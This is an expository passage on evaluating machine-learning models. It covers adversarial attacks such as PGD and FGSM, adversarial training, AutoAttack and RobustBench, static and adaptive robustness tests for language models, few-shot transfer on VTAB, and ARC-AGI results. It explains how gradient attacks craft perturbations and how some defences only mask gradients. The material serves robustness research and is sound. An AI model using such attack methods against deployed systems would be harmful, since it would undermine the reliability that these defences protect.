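$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ is the projection. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. It works well only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole budget.

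PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though a different change to the image would raise it more. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, and they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out rare points with much higher loss.

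### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the change to each image that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the training program takes a small batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. It runs PGD again for the next batch, because alterations found against the old weights may no longer cause errors with the new ones.

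For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. With the ten steps now common on CIFAR-10, each training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

The inner attack has to be strong enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of changes that FGSM makes but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they reached reasonable accuracy with ordinary training.

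### How weak attacks inflate scores

Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also cite an earlier defence, tested only with FGSM, that had a reported accuracy of 70% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.7. An opponent who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier's robust accuracy could be that high.

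Some defences defeat the usual attacks without making the model much more robust. For example, if a model first rounds its inputs to a few levels, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to step in. The damaging changes still exist, and an attack that doesn't rely on this gradient may find them.

AutoAttack is a standard suite meant to reduce both problems. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the previous attacks failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of PGD that use different losses and adjust their own step sizes, so a careless choice of settings can't weaken them. The third searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and the fourth is a black-box attack that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

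RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues fix the datasets and budgets and rerun the attacks themselves. They exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard attack is reliable on these. They also invite attacks designed for a particular model and list the lower score if one succeeds.

The choice of attack can affect measured accuracy more than the choice of defence. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one training method achieved 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. A network trained with FGSM at a perturbation budget of 16/255 achieved 74.61% accuracy on unaltered images but 0.00% under AutoAttack.

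The gap is usually smaller for well-trained models. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), ImageNet models scored about 2 to 6 points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. That is enough to change rankings. One model led another 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack difference is only seven images in 1,000, so the two models are probably about equally robust.

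### The best scores so far

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench's models with the best ordinary classifiers. The highest ImageNet score comes from a model that is not on the RobustBench leaderboard. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained this network, which has a billion weights, on about a billion captioned web images. All robust accuracies below are measured under AutoAttack.

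| Dataset and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images | Source of robust model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | Bunzel |
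| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% | Wang, Li and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 figure is far above the 45.8% of 2017, but the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images after a small change that people would barely notice. Bunzel notes that RobustBench had no models newer than 2024, so progress on this test seems to have slowed, or at least researchers have stopped submitting to it.

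Larger models and more data may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end graphics processors of the time.

This may be partly because some altered images no longer match their labels. The best model in that study failed on 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify these, and the researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. Some clearly showed a different kind of object.

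Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The researchers also estimate that people would label about 90% of all 10,000 images correctly, close to the predicted ceiling. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label every image that the model did, and it relies on three people who were not independent of the project. It is still good evidence that perturbations within a budget of 8/255 sometimes change the correct answer.

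### From one norm to another

Robustness under one norm need not carry over to another. Wang, Li and colleagues report scores for ImageNet models trained only against $\ell_\infty$ changes, including scores under an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 75, which is enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white. One typical model scored 55.8% under $\ell_\infty$, 44.7% under $\ell_2$ and 21.2% under $\ell_1$.

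The budgets are not equally severe, so these drops alone prove little, and comparing models is more informative. Of two networks from the same family, the larger scored higher under $\ell_\infty$ (57.7% against 56.3%) but lower under $\ell_2$ (47.0% against 49.4%) and $\ell_1$ (22.2% against 23.6%). The differences are small, but choosing by $\ell_\infty$ score would select the model that did worse under the other two norms.

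Some robustness gains carry over to other types of attack. The billion-weight model reached 70.4% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks and 46.7% under $\ell_1$ attacks without training against either. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that modest changes to architecture and training helped even more against these unseen attacks than against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

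A network can be trained against several norms at once, but gains on one often come at the expense of another. To address this, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate copy of the network for each norm and periodically averages the copies' weights. It reports better results on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ than earlier methods.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

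Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, while the same architecture scored 95.2% with ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether such a loss of accuracy is inevitable.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a case where it is. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are

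$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

Let $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is barely better than a coin toss, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the average.

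Now suppose an opponent may move every feature by $2\eta=0.06$. This hardly affects the first feature, which is always $+1$ or $-1$. But the opponent can shift the mean of every weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of their average then matches $y$ only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this choice. If its ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most

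$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit arises because an input whose first feature is $+1$ and whose weak features average about $-0.03$ could come from either class. It could be an unaltered example of class $-1$ with a misleading first feature, which describes 5% of that class, or an attacked example of class $+1$ with a correct first feature, which describes 95% of that class. The classifier has to give both the same answer, and answering $-1$ lowers robust accuracy on the second group by nineteen times as much as it raises ordinary accuracy on the first. More data can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the data distribution.

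*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in this construction are not proper adversarial examples. The objection has some force, because in the unaltered data an input whose weak features average $-0.03$ almost always belongs to class $-1$, so the opponent has in effect changed the correct answer.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image datasets are not like this. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between images of different classes. The closest such pair in CIFAR-10's training set is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the closest pair is 0.094 apart, three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

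They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart and the budget is below $r$. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If an opponent moves an image by less than $r$, the image is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays the same.

Both theorems are correct, but the first assumes that the classes overlap, while the second assumes that they are well separated. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that the second assumption is closer to real images. However, their result requires every possible image of each class, not just the training images, and doesn't show how to train such a classifier. They attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods, which leave a large gap between training and test accuracy. Adding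 dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap and improved both kinds of accuracy for some methods.

In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, the altered images were all within 8/255 of the originals, yet people sometimes saw a different object. A wide gap between the photographs in a dataset therefore doesn't determine what the images between them look like. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have to label some images as horses when people would label them differently.

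In practice, robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images, but the gap is shrinking. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. The average gap ranged from 3.5 points (CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_2$ budget) to 17.5 points (CIFAR-100). Only two robust models did better than their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

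Accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack can both improve with a larger model and dataset, but changing the training method can still raise one at the expense of the other. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved from a small model and dataset to much larger ones, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.0% to 83.3% and accuracy under PGD rose from 52.5% to 68.2%. When they kept the model and data the same and increased the number of attack steps in the final stage of training from one to three, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 50.6% to 52.5%.

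The trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy can disappear when the perturbations are very small. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.5/255 raised ordinary accuracy for transformers, a newer type of network, but lowered it for convolutional networks. The evidence is consistent with the trade-off being a limitation of current methods at the usual perturbation sizes, and does not show that every accurate image classifier must be vulnerable to attack.

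### Robust learning can need more data

Robust training may lower ordinary accuracy partly because there is too little data. Tsipras and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning can need more training data than ordinary learning.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features. In class $+1$, each feature has mean $+1$ or $-1$ in a fixed pattern, and in class $-1$ the signs are flipped. Each feature also has noise with standard deviation 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. After one example, the weights are mostly noise, but the errors largely cancel across the 10,000 features and ordinary accuracy is above 99.9%.

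An opponent who can move each feature by 0.5 pushes every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score of the correct class by $0.5\lVert w\rVert_1$, and the errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling. One example was enough for the ordinary task, but it leaves robust accuracy close to zero. With ten examples, the weights are less noisy and robust accuracy is about 99.6%.

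Results on real images show the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues replaced ImageNet's usual 1.3 million training images with a set of about 13 million and kept the amount of training the same. Accuracy under PGD attack rose by 1.4 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.0. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best CIFAR-10 model on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set.

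When training data are very scarce, adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, probably because the altered digits acted as extra training examples. With more data, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Static and adaptive tests of language models

Text has no agreed equivalent of an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so the threat model for a language model has to describe in words what the opponent may write, how many attempts they get and which of the system's responses they can see. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

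A static test measures how often a system correctly handles a fixed set of hostile inputs. It takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and uses the same inputs for every system. But the inputs aren't chosen for the particular system being tested, and developers can train on them if the set is public. In an adaptive test, the testers study the system, including its defences, and adjust their attacks based on what they learn.

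Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network resisted images altered to fool an ordinary network far better than it resisted attacks designed against it. Likewise, a language model's high score on a fixed set of attacks is only an upper bound on its robustness, which may be much lower.

Adaptive tests also give upper bounds, because the next team may find an attack that the last one missed. Croce and colleagues describe a study in which new adaptive attacks broke many published image defences whose developers had tried to run adaptive tests of their own. An adaptive score therefore depends on the testers' skill and effort, and comparing two systems is fair only if the testers had similar access, time and numbers of attempts.

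## Few-shot transfer: learning a new task from a handful of examples

A few-shot test includes some training, whereas a test of distribution shift or adversarial robustness begins after training has ended. For example, the system might learn from a few labelled photographs of each of thirty unfamiliar bird species before the tester scores it on other photographs of those species.

The score therefore describes a learning procedure. Let $A$ be that procedure, including any pre-trained model it starts from. Given a set $S$ of $n$ labelled examples, it produces a classifier $A(S)$. Its few-shot transfer score is

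$$\mathrm{few}_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim D_T^n}\big[\mathrm{acc}_{D_T}(A(S))\big].$$

Here $T$ is a task drawn from a range of tasks $P$, $D_T$ is the task's source of data, and $S$ contains $n$ examples drawn independently from that source. The inner average is needed because the score depends on which examples are drawn. If all five photographs of a heron show it in flight, the classifier may fail on standing herons, and its score would be different with another five photographs. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019) defines the score in nearly the same way but leaves the average over draws implicit.

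In a few-shot test the labels can change, whereas under distribution shift the task stays the same. The examples in $S$ come from the same source as the test photographs, and the difficulty is that there are so few of them.

### Three ways to adapt

The simplest procedure freezes the pre-trained network and fits only a new output layer. The network turns each photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called features, and the new layer computes a score for every class, $Wh(x)+b$. The class with the highest score becomes the label. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 features, so an output layer for thirty bird species has 61,470 adjustable numbers, compared with about 25 million in the whole network. Fitting only the output layer therefore takes fewer examples than fitting the whole network.

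However, a frozen network cannot recover information it has learned to discard. Zhai and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet's labels have learned to discard some properties of a scene that other tasks depend on. A network that only has to label a cat loses little by discarding the viewing angle, because the label is the same from every angle.

Fine-tuning the whole model avoids this problem because every weight can change, so the network can form whatever features the new task needs. But it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared fine-tuning with training a new layer on frozen features at different dataset sizes. With between 47 and 800 examples in total, the new layer did about as well as fine-tuning, or better. Fine-tuning did better than the new layer when there was more data,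 and on the full datasets it won in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

Large language models allow a third procedure, in-context learning. The user writes the examples into the prompt, followed by the new input, and the model predicts what should come next. In symbols, the classifier is

$$A(S)(x)=\arg\max_y\;p_\theta(y\mid x_1,y_1,\dots,x_n,y_n,x),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer and the weights $\theta$ are the same for every task. Only the model's internal activity changes as it reads the examples, and whatever it has picked up is gone once the prompt is. The procedure includes the wording of the prompt, the order of the examples and any reasoning that the model writes before it answers. All of these can change the score.

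The choice of procedure can also change which model looks better, so a claim that one model transfers better than another should name the procedure. Zhai and colleagues compared a network taken from an image generator with two networks that had learned from unlabelled images by working out how patches fit together. The generator's network scored 43.3% with frozen features, beating the other two, but both clearly beat it after fine-tuning.

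### VTAB-1k and tests with k examples per class

Zhai and colleagues built the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) for their study. Its few-shot version, VTAB-1k, has 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs, four use satellite or medical images, and eight involve predicting something about the structure of a scene, such as the number of objects or the distance to the nearest car. The overall score is the average of the 19 accuracies. Entrants may use any adaptation procedure and almost any pre-training data, but they may not pre-train on the test tasks, even on their images alone, without the labels.

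The apparent benefit of pre-training depended heavily on how much the networks were tuned. When Zhai and colleagues tried only four combinations of settings per task, a network pre-trained on ImageNet's labels averaged 65.6% and a network of similar design trained from scratch averaged 42.1%. They then ran a much larger search on the same tasks and labelled examples, which also allowed longer training and higher-resolution images. The averages rose to 71.2% and 59.2%, narrowing the gap from 23.5 points to 12.0.

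Many other few-shot tests fix the number of examples per class, usually written $k$. In an "$N$-way $k$-shot" test, the system sees $k$ examples of each of $N$ classes. Random guessing scores $1/N$, so 60% accuracy is three times chance with five classes but 60 times chance with a hundred. With a fixed total of 1,000 examples, $k$ varies widely between tasks. VTAB's tumour task has two classes, so it has 500 examples per class, which few people would call few-shot. CIFAR-100 has 10 per class, and a task with 397 kinds of scene has an average of two or three.

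The precision of the VTAB-1k average depends on both the test images and the training examples. According to *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), the 19 test sets range from 711 to 73,728 images. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 points on the smallest and 0.3 on the largest. These margins cover only the choice of test images. VTAB-1k supplies one set of 1,000 training examples per task, and Zhai and colleagues varied the random seed across three repeats, so the spread between runs doesn't measure how much the results would change with a different training set.

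The choice of tasks is probably a bigger source of uncertainty. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) ranked 32 models on VTAB using different combinations of its three groups of tasks, and concluded that a single aggregate score is a poor basis for deciding which model is best. In the results from Zhai and colleagues, networks trained on unlabelled images were far behind those trained with labels on ordinary photographs but slightly ahead on scene structure, which suggests that a benchmark with more tasks of one kind would favour one group of models. The method of averaging mattered much less, since seven alternatives to the plain mean all gave nearly the same ranking.

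### Learning curves

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of examples. Few-shot transfer at a given $n$ is the curve's height at $n$, and sample efficiency is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy. A single point on the curve can't show whether a model started high because of its pre-training or improved quickly with more examples, or whether another model would overtake it at a slightly larger $n$.

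Zhai and colleagues also ran every task with its full training set, which gives a second point on each curve. The table shows accuracies after the larger search over settings.

| Task | From scratch, 1,000 examples | Pre-trained, 1,000 examples | From scratch, full data | Pre-trained, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cat and dog | 48.0% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.4% | 48.9% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
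| Tumours in tissue images | 77.0% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 87.3% |
| Height of the camera above an object | 79.1% | 57.8% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 59.2% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 91.1% |

On average, the benefit of pre-training shrinks from 12.0 points with 1,000 examples to 4.7 with the full dataset. On two of the tasks in the table, the better network changes with the amount of data, which a test at only one size would not have shown. For tissue images, the pre-trained network is better with 1,000 examples and worse with the full dataset. For camera height, it is 21 points worse with 1,000 examples but better with the full dataset. Its poor result with 1,000 examples fits the idea that ImageNet's labels teach a network to ignore viewpoint.

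When Kornblith and colleagues trained networks to name aircraft models, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning a pre-trained network at only 16 examples per class, or 1,600 in all. On other datasets, fine-tuning stayed ahead with far more examples than that.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict transfer?

A separate transfer test would be unnecessary if a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its transfer score well enough. Kornblith and colleagues adapted 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, to each of 12 other image datasets. They put accuracies on a logit scale, averaged them over the datasets, and found a correlation with ImageNet accuracy of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 for fine-tuning.

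Most of this evidence concerns transfer with moderate or plentiful data, because the datasets had between 20 and 5,000 training images per class. Averaging over datasets also hides differences between them. The correlation of 0.99 held only because Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all the networks in the same way. With the publicly released versions, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant.

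They traced the difference to four choices in how developers had trained some of the public networks, including dropout and label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Together, these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point. But with frozen features, their effect on transfer was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks. Fine-tuning removed most of this effect, presumably because it could repair the features.

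When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same network designs from scratch on each new dataset, the designs that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more accurate on the larger datasets, with a correlation of 0.86. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples, the correlation was 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance. Part of the high correlation after pre-training therefore arises because some designs learn well from plenty of data, whatever the subject.

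The relation is weaker on datasets collected for practical purposes. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-world Datasets?*, tested pre-trained models on six such datasets, including images from camera traps and satellites. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%, a wider range than in the earlier study, which would normally make a correlation stronger. The likelier explanation is that most of the 12 earlier datasets contain ordinary photographs of objects, animals and scenes, much like ImageNet, while images from a camera trap at night look different. An ecologist choosing a model would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of their own photographs than from the ImageNet ranking.

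### Chollet's measure of intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Chollet argues against measuring skill alone, because developers can produce skill at any single task by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. A program that plays Go better than any person may be unable to learn another game. Roughly, the formal definition divides the difficulty of the generalisation by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages over tasks. It relies on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which nobody can compute in general, so researchers need a test that approximates the measure.

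Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a puzzle with its own rule. The solver sees pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. The rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to work out the result for a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but requires more steps of reasoning.

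The adaptation procedures from image classification also apply to these puzzles. One is in-context learning, in which a user puts the grid pairs in a language model's prompt. Language models that answer directly do badly at this, but those that first write out long chains of reasoning do much better. Another method, test-time training, fine-tunes a network on each puzzle's pairs before it answers. It reached 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles in 2024 and 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2's in 2025. Chollet and colleagues also describe CompressARC, a system with no pre-training that trains a tiny new network on each puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, so pre-training is not the only source of few-shot ability.

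*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams have since passed the 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles needed for the competition's main prize. In the results announced on December 4, 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25%, a figure also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

The newest version replaces grid pairs with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's account of the test, explains that the player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few possible actions, but must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Experience here means actions taken rather than labelled examples, which stretches the definition of few-shot transfer but keeps its purpose.

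If a typical successful human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system's score for that level is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap for very fast solutions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A system can therefore solve some levels and still get a very low overall score. In a five-level game, for example, a system that completes only the first two levels, with twice the human number of actions, scores 5%.

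The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score in July as 7.78%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

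| Model, late 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | no score given | Faisal |

Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6. Because the weights are identical, this is the clearest case of a few-shot test measuring the procedure as well as the model. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, but the adapter score seems the better guide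 to what the system can do. Neither feature is specific to these games, and human players also remember what they were thinking.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. On this measure, it learns new games at least as efficiently as people do. But the score counts only actions, not the computation between moves, which cost about $19,000 for the 55 games in the adapter run, or what the model learned in pre-training. Chollet's original definition counts past experience against the learner, and it is still unclear how the model compares with people by that standard.

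### Is the new task really new?

A few-shot score is meant to measure how much a system can learn from $n$ examples. If pre-training already covered the task, the examples may only bring out what the model already learned. This is the main threat to the validity of these tests, and the cat and dog breeds in VTAB are a mild case. Kornblith and colleagues note that most of those breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. VTAB's rule against pre-training on the test images does not prevent this overlap, so a network that scored 90.4% after 1,000 examples was mostly matching categories it had already learned to new labels.

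By contrast, pre-training on ImageNet helped little with cars. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the Stanford Cars dataset, but it sorts them into ten broad classes, whereas Stanford Cars distinguishes 196 makes and models. With the full Stanford Cars dataset, pre-training raised the accuracy of the best network that Kornblith and colleagues tried from 92.7% to only 93.3%. Pre-training on pictures of the right kind of object apparently helps little if the labels don't make the distinctions that the new task requires.

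The usual defence is to keep the test tasks secret, which stops a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop developers from training it on thousands of similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a process in which a model invents new puzzles in the public format, solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeated millions of times, this can cover the space of puzzles so densely that a secret puzzle is close to one the model has trained on.

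Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or by accident. Their evidence is a fragment of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzle as a grid of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It still wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. This is strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in its training data, but Chollet and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much that raised the score.

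Test makers have responded by making the private tasks different in kind from the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and rely on mostly different mechanics. The designers also check that games differ from each other. They treat two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

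The foundation also refuses to count scores on the public games, because a harness can greatly raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. It hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0.0% on another. Zeng and colleagues later raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33% to 95.35% on the public set with a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. Some of that gain may well carry over to unfamiliar games, but scores on the public set don't measure how much.

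This affects how to interpret the scores from late 2026. Chen's 91.25% comes from private puzzles and a system that ran offline, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain it. But entrants build their systems for ARC puzzles, so the result shows that a prepared system can solve new puzzles of a known type. General models are meant to be tested on ARC-AGI-3 without special preparation. But the format had been public for months when GPT-6 Astra was tested, and outsiders cannot check its training data for similar games. Such games alone are unlikely to explain its score of 99.9%, because the private games have unfamiliar mechanics.

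If a model can attempt a task with no examples, comparing its scores before and after it sees some gives a rough estimate of how much it learned from them. If BioCLIP 2, the species model tested at camera traps, scored 85% on a set of birds before seeing any labelled photographs and 90% after five of each, most of the final score would have come from pre-training. This comparison can overstate what the examples taught, because a model may already distinguish the birds but not link them to the names used in the test. Its score would then rise sharply after five examples, although it had learned only the names. The distinction doesn't matter to an ecologist who only wants the photographs labelled, unless the next survey includes species that pre-training didn't cover.

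## Why the scores can differ: a worked example with two classifiers

A small example with invented numbers illustrates how the classifier that scores higher on one test can score lower on another. Every score follows from a short calculation, so the differences can't come from a weak attack or a small test set.

The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature has mean $2y$, and 100 weak features each have mean $0.3y$. All the features have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. In a wildlife photograph, the strong feature might measure the stripes on an animal's face, and the weak ones might measure slight differences in the texture of its fur. Classifier A uses only the strong feature, and classifier B uses only the sum of the weak ones.

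This resembles the construction that Tsipras and colleagues used to show that robustness can reduce accuracy, except that the strong feature is now Gaussian too. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) makes the same change.

### Ordinary accuracy

Both classifiers compute a weighted sum of the features, $w\cdot x$, and predict its sign. A has weight 1 on the strong feature and 0 on each weak one. B has weight 0 on the strong feature and 1 on each weak one.

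Let $\mu$ be the list of feature means for class $+1$, so that $x$ is $y\mu$ plus noise. The answer is right when $y(w\cdot x)$ is positive. This quantity is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert w\rVert_2$, so

$$\mathrm{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\right).$$

For A the ratio is 2, which gives an accuracy of 97.7%. For B the signal is $100\times0.3=30$ and the noise is $\sqrt{100}=10$, so the ratio is 3 and the accuracy is 99.9%.

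A classifier using one weak feature would be right only 61.8% of the time, but adding up 100 such features multiplies the signal by 100 and the noise by only 10. Ordinary accuracy depends on the ratio of total signal to total noise.

### Accuracy under attack

Now let an opponent change every feature by up to $e$. The worst change pushes every feature towards the wrong class and lowers $y(w\cdot x)$ by $e\lVert w\rVert_1$, so robust accuracy is

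$$\mathrm{rob}_e=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-e\lVert w\rVert_1}{\lVert w\rVert_2}\right).$$

This formula is exact. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives a general version that covers other limits on the attack.

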